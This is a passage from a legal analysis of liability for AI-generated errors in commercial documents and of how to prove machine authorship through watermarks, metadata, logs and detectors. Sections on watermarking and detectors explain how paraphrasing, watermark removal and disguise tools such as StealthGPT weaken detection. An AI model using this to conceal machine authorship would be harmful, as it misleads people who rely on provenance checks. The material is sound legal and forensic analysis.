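A business might try to avoid the Act by wording its notice so that no duty arises, as Heller did before the Act existed. The House of Lords dealt with this in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, where a surveyor had failed to notice that a chimney had lost its support, and the chimney later collapsed. The mortgage application form and the report both said that the surveyor accepted no responsibility. The judges asked whether he would have owed the buyer a duty without the notice. He would have, so the notice had to be reasonable, and the judges held that it was not.

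Lord Griffiths suggested considering whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the claimant could reasonably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear or insure the loss. A consultancy's commercial client can negotiate terms and could have read the lease itself, which favours the consultancy. But looking up a rent is easy, and professional firms normally insure against such mistakes. A complete exclusion would therefore be hard to defend, though a cap reflecting the fee and the available insurance would have a better chance of being upheld.

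Courts look closely at the defendant's insurance when deciding whether a cap on liability is reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software company's error overstated a council's population, so the council set its local tax too low. The contract capped the company's liability at £100,000, although the company had £50m of insurance, and the courts held the cap unreasonable. The consultancy could use this case against a developer that tried to limit its liability to £6,000, the price of a year's subscription.

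Smith was buying a modest house, and the judges said that exclusions might well be reasonable for industrial property or very expensive homes. Defendants have done better in later cases. In *McCullagh v Lane Fox* (1996), an estate agent told a buyer that a garden was almost twice its real size, but the printed particulars disclaimed responsibility, and the agent won. In *IFE Fund v Goldman Sachs* (2007), an investment fund relied on a bank's information memorandum about a takeover. The bank had stated that it had not verified the contents, and the Court of Appeal held that the bank owed the fund no duty of care. The result would have been different if the bank had known that the memorandum was misleading.

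These cases are hard to reconcile completely with *Smith v Eric S Bush*. The High Court set out a useful test in *Raiffeisen v RBS* (2010) when it asked whether a clause tries to "rewrite history". The notice "we have made no statement about the rent" does this if it appears in a memorandum that states the rent, whereas "this rent is AI-generated and unchecked" describes what happened.

Section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 imposes the same test of reasonableness when a false statement leads to a contract with the person who made it. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), a landlord told a prospective tenant that it knew of no environmental problems, then learned of asbestos in the warehouse and did not correct its answer. In the lease, the tenant acknowledged that it had not relied on anything the landlord had said. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord could not use this clause,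 because the clause would have made written answers to a tenant's questions almost worthless. The seller in version A would face a similar objection if the buyer's solicitor had asked about the rent and received the invented figure in reply.

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives more protection to individuals acting outside their business. An exclusion does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. A firm that sells a service to a consumer cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care. The Act would protect someone who hired a surveyor to report on a future home, but not the buyer of a commercial building.

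Singapore uses a version of the 1977 Act too. In the Business Times' *Chatbot glitches* (2025), two Singapore lawyers argue that "We are not responsible for AI errors" is unlikely to be a reasonable term. They rely on a September 2025 decision in which the High Court penalised a lawyer for citing fake cases and called the failure to check them negligent. That reasoning goes too far, because exclusion clauses exist to cover negligence, and none would pass the reasonableness test if negligence made them unreasonable. Their stronger argument is that the Act also restricts standard terms that let a business deliver something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. A consultancy that promised research and delivered AI-generated guesswork would face the same restriction under the English Act.

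No notice protects people from liability for their own fraud. In *Pearson v Dublin Corporation* (1907), the contract for a sewage works required the contractor to check the site, but the House of Lords held that this would not defeat a claim if the plans had been fraudulent. A firm might be able to exclude liability for an employee's fraud. In *HIH v Chase Manhattan* (2003), the House of Lords left open whether the law allows a party to exclude liability for its agent's fraud, and said that doing so would require unmistakable words.

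### Non-reliance clauses in the United States

American contracts often include a non-reliance clause, in which the buyer agrees that it did not rely on statements outside the contract. Some states enforce these clauses even against a claim of fraud. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), the buyer of a lease said the sellers had lied about a building's running costs. The contract stated that the sellers had made no representations about rents or expenses, and New York's highest court dismissed the claim because the clause specifically covered the subject of the alleged lie. A vaguer clause would not have been enough. New York courts make an exception for facts only the seller could know, but that exception would not help a buyer who could have read the lease.

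Delaware enforces clauses that limit liability between experienced businesses, within limits. *Abry Partners v. F&W Acquisition* (2006) concerned a publishing company sold for $500m under a contract that capped the buyer's claims at $20m. The court held that the cap could not protect a seller that had deliberately lied in the contract itself. California goes further and does not let a party contract out of liability for its own fraud.

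In *FdG Logistics v. A&R Logistics* (2016), a court held that under Delaware law a disclaimer of reliance must come from the buyer. A label on a memorandum comes only from the issuer, so it is not a promise by the reader, but it may be evidence that relying on the text was unjustified.

### Four notices on the memorandum

Suppose first that the memorandum still says "by our research team" on its cover, and has this footer on every page: "AI tools may have been used in preparing this document. We accept no responsibility for its accuracy." The buyer could hardly deny seeing the footer, but its first sentence would be true of most business documents in 2026, and the buyer could not tell from it that the rent is any less reliable than the address. The cover also contradicts it. The second sentence has more legal force. It helps the website most, because a court would hesitate to impose a duty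 on its operator even without a footer. The seller would have to show that its disclaimer was reasonable. The consultancy would find it harder still to rely on the footer, because adding one to the finished work cannot normally change a contract already made.

A label beside the figure instead of the footer, such as "£140,000 (AI-generated, not checked against the lease)", would protect a defendant much better than the other three options. The buyer would know which number to check and where to look, and a buyer who paid £2.0m without doing so would have a very weak case in negligence. The label also changes what the issuer has said, so there may be no misrepresentation. A seller that knew the real rent would probably still be liable. So would the consultancy, because the label would amount to a written admission that it had not done the research, though the client would have to explain why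 it went ahead without asking for the research. If the label were only "AI-generated", a buyer might reasonably suppose that the software had read the lease.

Adding "checked by our analysts" to an AI label removes most of the protection the label gives the issuer, because it reassures readers who might otherwise have doubted the figures. It also supplies the assumption of responsibility that an openly machine-written text might otherwise lack. If the analysts checked a rent figure but misread the lease, the issuer has to defend the quality of the check. If the issuer knew that nobody had checked anything, it is worse off than if it had used no label, because it has lied about the one thing that would have reassured the buyer, and no disclaimer will protect it from a claim in deceit.

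A warning that appears only in the terms of service can form part of a contract even if the buyer never opened them. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that a lottery player who believed she had won £1m was bound by the online terms she had clicked to accept. But if a free web page only links to its terms at the bottom, and users don't have to click to accept them, there may be no contract. A warning that the buyer had no reason to see also doesn't make their reliance less reasonable. Such terms can only exclude liability, and a court could still find them unreasonable or, for a consumer, unfair.

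AI products differ in where they put the warning. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that ChatGPT already displays one, whereas Grok's is in its terms and not on the screen where users type. The chatbot in the Hangzhou case had warnings in both places.

### Whether labels only move the loss

If a label fully protected the issuer from liability, the issuer would save the cost of checking and pay nothing when the figure was wrong. The reader would bear the £300,000 overpayment. The next memorandum would be no more accurate, and might be less so, because the issuer would have less reason to check it.

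Using a label instead of checking the content is wasteful when the issuer could check it for less than its readers would spend in total. Suppose a seller sends 20 bidders a memorandum that describes a lease. The seller could check the description against its own copy of the lease for £50. If it adds a label instead, and each bidder spends £50 on the same check, the seller saves £50 and the bidders spend £1,000.

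For the free website, by contrast, it is cheaper to leave the checking to buyers. Checking all 50,000 leases at £200 each would cost the operator £10m. If 1% of the pages lead to a purchase, 500 buyers could check their own buildings for £100,000 in total. Only the buyers know which buildings matter, so a label telling them to check the lease is a sensible way to divide the work.

But this works only if the label does send them there. In most of the experiments on labels, readers who saw one trusted the text less but made much the same decisions. The law may still treat those readers as warned, because the test is what a reasonable person would have done. If so, the label shifts the loss to readers without much changing what they do. Section 2(3) of the 1977 Act partly addresses this by providing that knowing about a notice does not by itself mean that a person accepted the risk.

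Defenders of labels can fairly reply that some readers want a free rough figure and would rather have a labelled page than no page. An operator that had to compensate every reader who relied on the page would probably close the site or charge for access, and readers who wanted a reliable figure could already pay a surveyor.

They also argue that a notice has to give some protection, or issuers will have no reason to be honest. The Business Council of New York State, an employers' group, makes this point in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, which opposes a bill on chatbots that act as professionals. The group objects that an operator could face what it calls strict liability for honest conduct, even if its chatbot clearly disclosed that it was an AI and never claimed any credentials. But issuers already have a reason to be honest under English law, because an honest label can keep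 the claim out of deceit, where the damages are usually higher.

Courts should give a notice more weight the more a reader can learn from it. "Not checked against the lease" should count for a lot, because a buyer can act on it, but a general warning on every page also appears on text that is correct, so it should count for little. English courts can do this under the existing tests of reasonable reliance and reasonable exclusion.

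### Bills in New York and Congress

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), bill A222-A, would stop a business from disclaiming liability when a chatbot that stands in for a human representative gives a user materially wrong information and the user loses money. Telling users that they are talking to a machine would not be enough to avoid liability. The business would not be liable if it corrected the information and substantially or completely cured the harm within 30 days of hearing about it. The bill would not apply to developers that only license their technology to the business.

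This would suit a case like *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where the airline could have ended the matter by paying a few hundred dollars. It would help the buyer of the building only if the rent figure came from a chatbot rather than a memorandum. The drafting also leaves unclear whether a ban on disclaiming liability creates any liability, so a court might still ask whether the operator owed a duty of care. A separate clause makes the business responsible for accuracy, but only for information about its own policies, products and terms.

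The bill has not passed. PRIA's bill tracker, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, lists its last action as a transfer to another committee in March 2026. The two-year session ends at the close of 2026, so if the bill does not pass by then, its sponsor would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

An earlier version of the bill that the Business Council opposed, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have let people sue for actual damages if a chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give. Under the version amended in May 2026, only the state's attorney general could enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The bill now covers operators that knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a professional, which is closer to what the Business Council wanted, but an AI notice is still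 no defence. Its list of professions includes law, medicine and engineering but not accountancy, so it would miss much financial advice.

The same bill requires an AI notice at least as large as the biggest text on the website. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee backed the bill in the association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but called the size rule impracticable. The May amendment kept the rule. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, the bill went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, with no vote listed after that.

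New York's legislature passed a bill requiring every generative AI system to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate", but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. According to Campbell, she objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach", covering even artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and might violate free-speech protections. Technology trade groups had lobbied against it. The veto may not be much of a setback for people who have lost money, because a compulsory warning would have given each operator an argument that its users should have known better. A222-A, which would have limited that argument, was still in committee.

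A federal bill would make disclosure a route to immunity. Under the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, a developer would not be liable for errors its product made when a licensed professional used it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to:

- publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations;
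- publish the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, apart from trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- give professionals clear documentation of how the product fails and what it is suitable for.

It would have 30 days to update these after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

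Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, denies that this is blanket immunity. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she says that disclosure lets professionals make informed choices about their tools, and that they remain responsible for their advice. That division of responsibility is reasonable if the professional reads the documentation and is solvent. But if the professional is insolvent, the loss falls on the client, who may never see a model card.

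The RISE Act would make less difference to the building's buyer than to an injured patient, because the buyer's claim against the developer, for purely financial loss, is already weak. The Act would give the developer no immunity in version C, where no professional served the buyer, or in version B if the consultancy's analyst had no licence. The consultancy might lose more than the buyer, since "civil liability" could be read to include its own contract claim against the developer. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in the Senate Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

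House Democrat Lori Trahan has proposed a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

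## Proving that a text was machine-written

A buyer who complains about undisclosed AI use has to prove that AI was used. Evidence of how a text was produced, called provenance evidence, includes watermarks, signed file data, logs, drafts and the results of detection software. The defendant or the model's developer usually holds the best evidence.

This evidence matters to only some parts of a claim. If the memorandum's silence implied that a person had written or checked it, evidence that a model wrote it helps to show that the implication was false. Records of the instructions given to the model can show what the issuer knew, and so support an allegation of recklessness. Timestamps can show how long the issuer had to check the text. If a model finished the memorandum at 4.02pm and the consultancy emailed it at 4.05pm, it is hard to believe that anyone compared it with a 60-page lease in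 those three minutes.

The buyer needs the lease to prove that the rent was wrong. Proof that a machine wrote the text doesn't establish that error, nor does it establish carelessness, since a careful firm may use a model and a lazy analyst can make up a rent without one. In the pupil barrister's case, the judge ordered her to pay costs even though he could not tell whether she had used AI.

Suspicion often begins with the text. In the Deloitte case, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to books that did not exist. Journalists reported this, and the firm later confirmed in a letter that its staff had used AI.

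### Statistical watermarks

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at many points several tokens would do almost equally well. Watermarking makes use of this freedom. In the method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), it works as follows:

1. Before each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest.
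2. It makes the model somewhat more likely to choose a favoured word.
3. Later, someone who has the key reconstructs the lists and counts the favoured words in the text.
4. That person compares the count with what chance would produce.

The usual score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of words (strictly, tokens), G is the number from the favoured lists, and γ is the share of favoured words expected by chance. The top line is the surplus of favoured words. The bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies by chance.

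Suppose an expert counts 130 favoured words in a 200-word passage, where chance alone would produce about 100. The surplus is 30 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Only about 1 in 75,000 passages without a watermark would score that high. The probability that a person wrote the passage is a different figure, because it also depends on the other evidence.

A usable watermark has to bias a model's choices considerably more than a coin weighted 51 to 49, the comparison used in ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. The article claims that the coin's bias becomes visible after hundreds of tosses, but even 10,000 tosses would typically give a z-score of only about 2.

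Paraphrasing weakens the signal because the new words are on the favoured list only by chance. If an analyst's rewriting halves the surplus, the count falls to 115 and z to about 2.1, a score that about 1 in 50 unmarked passages would reach. The expert would then need a passage four times as long to get back to 4.2. Changing one word can also spoil the test for the next, because the software used the original word to choose the list for the next word. In a later study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise watermarked text that people had thoroughly paraphrased.

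Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic introduced a watermark for new Claude models in August 2026. It adds no hidden characters and cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. Detecting this watermark might therefore show that Claude helped to write the memorandum, but not whether the consultancy's analyst or somebody further up the chain had used it.

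A watermark would not prove that Claude composed the text, either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a mark may appear on human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. The consultancy could say that its analyst wrote every sentence in Polish and used Claude to translate them. A watermark also cannot show where one number came from, because the signal comes from many small choices between words. The analyst might have typed £140,000 into a passage that Claude otherwise wrote.

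### Signed metadata

A developer can use metadata, the information a file carries about itself, to record that AI generated a PDF or Word document, and when. The software calculates a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the content) and signs both the hash and the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the developer's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the signed content has not changed. According to the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, Claude attaches such records to some generated files using C2PA, an industry standard.

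A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high z-score because it does not depend on word counts, and forging it would normally require the secret key. But the signature is easy to lose. The analyst who pasted a chatbot's answer into the firm's own template would have left the signed record behind without meaning to hide anything.

Word-processing software also adds unsigned metadata, such as the author's name, the date of creation and the total editing time. Anyone can change these fields, and copying a document may reset them, so they need support from other evidence. Still, the buyer's barrister could ask why a 12-page memorandum shows only four minutes of editing time. The buyer should keep the original file, because a printed copy or a screenshot does not preserve the metadata.

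### Logs, prompts and drafts

A record of the conversation with the model is usually the clearest evidence. If a log shows that a model produced the same 900 words an hour before the consultancy sent them, the buyer does not need statistical evidence of machine authorship. The prompts may be more revealing than the answer, because they can show whether the analyst gave the model the lease and whether anyone told it to make the result look like a research team's work. The log can also show whether the output included a warning that the model could not find the rent.

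In an English claim, the consultancy would have to disclose relevant documents under its control, including any it has a right to copy. It can normally export conversations from its own account, so the buyer should ask the consultancy for them before approaching the developer. In the Business and Property Courts, which hear many commercial claims, a party must also disclose documents it knows harm its case. Conversations with a chatbot after the dispute begins may also have to be disclosed. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case were not privileged.

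Getting logs from the developer is harder. An English court can order a company outside the lawsuit to disclose documents, but the order may be hard to enforce in California. The buyer might instead ask an American federal court, which can order the company to produce evidence for use in foreign proceedings. The logs may also have been deleted, since OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it.

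A court can suspend such deletion. In May 2025, a New York judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted it for their copyright claims. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September. The court later required OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, without users' identities. A judge would be unlikely to order anything so burdensome for one building, but might well order a developer to preserve the records of a named account.

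Drafts can help the defendant. Suppose the consultancy has a saved draft in which an analyst corrected six figures and wrote the relevant page of the lease beside each. That draft is good evidence of care, even if the analyst missed a seventh error.

If no record survives, an expert could give the model the same prompt again. But a model's answers to the same prompt usually vary, so failing to reproduce the memorandum would prove little. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial.

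### AI-text detectors

A detector looks for features typical of machine writing, such as predictable wording, so it does not need a watermark. Developers usually train it on large numbers of human and machine texts to tell the two apart. Anyone can run a detector on a memorandum without the issuer's cooperation.

The result depends on three numbers: how likely machine authorship was before the test, how often the detector recognises machine text, and how often it wrongly flags human text (the false-positive rate). Suppose that, on the other evidence, there is a 20% chance that a model wrote the memorandum, and the detector recognises 90% of machine text. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a positive result:

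P(machine | positive) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

where f is the false-positive rate. It may help to imagine 1,000 similar memoranda, 200 of which a model wrote. The detector flags 180 of the 200.

| False-positive rate | Human texts flagged | Probability that a flagged text is machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 800 | 180 ÷ 188, about 96% |
| 10% | 80 of 800 | 180 ÷ 260, about 69% |

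Both results exceed the 50% that a civil claimant needs to prove a fact, but the second would probably not satisfy an American court that required clear and convincing evidence of fraud. The second is also sensitive to the starting figure. If the other evidence suggested only a 5% chance of machine authorship, the same positive result with a 10% false-positive rate would leave the probability at about 32%, and the buyer would fail to prove that the text was machine-written. A second detector may add little, because programs trained on similar texts tend to make similar mistakes.

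The best detectors have improved greatly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on texts of different genres and lengths. The best, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages, and was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. When the researchers disguised the machine text with a program called StealthGPT, another commercial detector, GPTZero, missed about half or more of it in most genres, while Pangram remained accurate.

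Edited text is harder to classify, partly because there may no longer be a simple answer to whether a machine wrote it. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai, Emi and colleagues, some of them from the company behind Pangram, trained a detector to estimate how much AI editing a text contains. When it sorted texts into human, machine and mixed, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 90.4%. This is impressive, but a court would want to know how the detector performs on property memoranda, which people tend to write in stock phrases even without AI.

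Editing a machine-written text weakens the evidence from a negative detector result more than from a positive one. If editing reduces the detection rate from 90% to 50% and the false-positive rate stays at 1%, a positive result still raises the probability of machine authorship from 20% to about 93%. A negative result lowers the probability from 20% to only 11%, compared with about 2% for unedited text.

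Some people can also identify machine-written text very accurately. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used language models for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was machine-written. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. Unlike software that reports only a percentage, such a reader could explain the reasons for a conclusion and answer questions about it in court.

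### The EU Code of Practice

Some of this evidence is becoming easier to obtain because the AI Act requires developers to mark machine-generated text. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026, sets out how they can do so. The code is voluntary and creates no duties beyond those in the Act (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

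For text, the code says that:

- developers must watermark free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer or the words on a web page, if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words;
- they must also add signed, time-stamped metadata to formats that can carry it, such as PDF and Word files;
- they must provide free detection tools, although developers with fewer than one million monthly users may charge for very heavy use;
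- they must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that a reader does not have to try every company's tool in turn;
- they may keep logs of output, but do not have to.

A claimant can download a signed detection result with a timestamp, a hash of the text and a reference to the tool that checked it. This makes it hard for the defendant to argue that the claimant tested a different document. The detection service must delete the text after the check, so the claimant has to keep a copy. If a developer replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise old marks, which is useful because a claimant in England often has six years to sue.

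Watermark detectors are meant to be free, but developers may restrict those for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can mislead. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible, along with selected businesses that need to check their own output. A property buyer's solicitor does not obviously qualify, but a university computer scientist hired as the solicitor's expert might.

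There is also no agreed way to measure how well the marks work. Garina points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026) that developers will at first rely on their own tests. An expert who tells a court that a watermark detector is wrong once in 100,000 cases may therefore be repeating a figure from the company that built it. The code's drafters considered detectors that work without marks too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

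Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the first draft required logging where necessary, while the final code makes it optional. This protects users' privacy but deprives claimants of what would often be their best evidence. The final code also says that an issuer relying on the exception for human-reviewed text need only keep an overview of its review process, not a record of each review. The issuer could therefore comply with the code and still have no evidence of how anyone checked the rent in a particular report.

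A watermark cannot disprove an issuer's claim that somebody reviewed a text, because the mark dates from before any review, but it can prompt questions about that review. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* advises companies to look closely at public reports on financial and economic developments. A regulator who found a watermark in an unlabelled report of that kind could reasonably ask the company who had reviewed it.

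### Why a missing mark proves little

A seller may run the memorandum through a detector, find no watermark and say that this proves a person wrote it. There are many other explanations:

- The model may be too old. Anthropic's marks began with models launched after 2 August 2026, and the Act gave existing systems until 2 December.
- The seller may have used the model in the wrong place. OpenAI's plan, as reported by Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, covers text generated in the EU, so a memorandum from London might carry no mark.
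- The developer may not have signed the code, or the seller may have run an open model on its own computers and switched the watermark off.
- The passage may be too short, or consist mostly of figures.
- Someone may have rewritten the text, translated it or mixed it with other writing.
- The seller may have used the wrong company's detector.

Suppose only 30% of machine-written memoranda carry a detectable mark, and the other evidence suggests a 20% chance that a model wrote this one. Finding no mark lowers that chance only to about 15%. That helps the seller, but an analyst with dated notes from the lease would be much better evidence.

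A missing mark will become more informative if marking becomes nearly universal and survives ordinary editing. Even then, a court could infer little from its absence if the seller had deliberately removed the mark.

The buyer also cannot rely merely on the claim that software could have written the memorandum. The Canadian Judicial Council takes this approach to claims that a recording is a deepfake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that, under the Council's guidance, judges should decide such claims on the rest of the evidence, without accepting them merely because the technology exists or dismissing them out of hand.

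### Lost and destroyed records

An English solicitor must tell a client to preserve relevant documents, including electronic ones due for routine deletion, as soon as litigation is in prospect. American parties have a similar duty once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. For a machine-written memorandum, the records worth keeping include:

- the prompts, any standing instructions and the model's answers;
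- the name and version of the model, and its settings;
- the documents that the analyst gave it;
- every draft, with dates, and any notes of checking;
- the file and email that the buyer received.

The buyer's solicitor should list these in the first letter, because someone told only to "preserve all documents" may not think to keep a chat history. The buyer also has to keep records, particularly of what they read and why they offered £2.0m.

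English courts have long drawn inferences against people who destroy or withhold evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Because the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. The modern approach is more cautious. In *Malhotra v Dhawan* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that deliberately destroying evidence damages a party's credibility and can settle a doubt about whom to believe, but that a judge who has reached a clear view on the other evidence need not change that view.

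Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. Suppose the consultancy's chatbot account deletes conversations after 30 days, and nobody turns the deletion off when the buyer's letter arrives on day 20. If the consultancy failed to take reasonable steps to keep the conversations, and nothing can replace them, the court may take measures to cure any harm to the buyer's case. It can tell the jury to assume that the conversations were unfavourable only if the consultancy intended to deprive the buyer of them. A partner who told the analyst to delete the chat would face that more serious sanction.

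Firms generally have no duty to keep every prompt before a dispute is in prospect, so routine deletion at that stage is usually innocent. Professional rules may require more. For example, a surveyor who kept no record of why the AI output seemed reliable has broken the profession's standard and also lacks the document that would have shown they took care.

Missing records can hurt whichever side has the burden of proof. In negligence, the buyer must prove lack of care, so missing records may protect the consultancy unless the judge draws an inference from their absence. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act, the seller must prove it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said. That will be very difficult if it has no log, no draft and no note of anyone opening the lease, even if it deleted everything in good faith.

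### Admissibility and proposed Rule 707

English civil judges admit most relevant evidence and then decide how much weight to give it. A party needs the court's permission to call an expert, and a judge may refuse to hear computer scientists on word frequencies when documents such as a lease and the AI prompts are enough to decide the case.

American federal courts have more rules for admitting this evidence. The memorandum itself causes little difficulty, because the buyer offers it to show what the seller said, not to show that the rent was £140,000. But the buyer has to authenticate a detector's result, and Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this through evidence that a process or system produces an accurate result. Some critics think the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a memo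 warning the federal rule-makers that repealing the rule could have unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence. If an expert relies on the detector, Rule 702 also requires that the expert's methods be reliable and reliably applied to the facts.

Proposed Rule 707 would fill the gap that appears when a party offers the detector's score without an expert, perhaps through an office assistant who pasted in the text and printed the answer. In the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair (Furman, 2026) explains that the assistant might know nothing about how the system works, and that nobody can cross-examine software. The revised draft would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party offering it would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the system was reliable, although a court could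 accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A trained detector clearly fits this definition, but a program that counts favoured words and calculates a z-score may not, even though its result needs just as much explanation.

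Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The public could comment on the original draft from August 2025 to February 2026. Some critics thought it premature or too broad, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts already faced the problem. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the draft redundant. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* recounts that the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it, and that the committee above it took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward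 mothballing" the project. For now, a buyer who wants a federal court to rely on a detector should call an expert who can explain its error rate.
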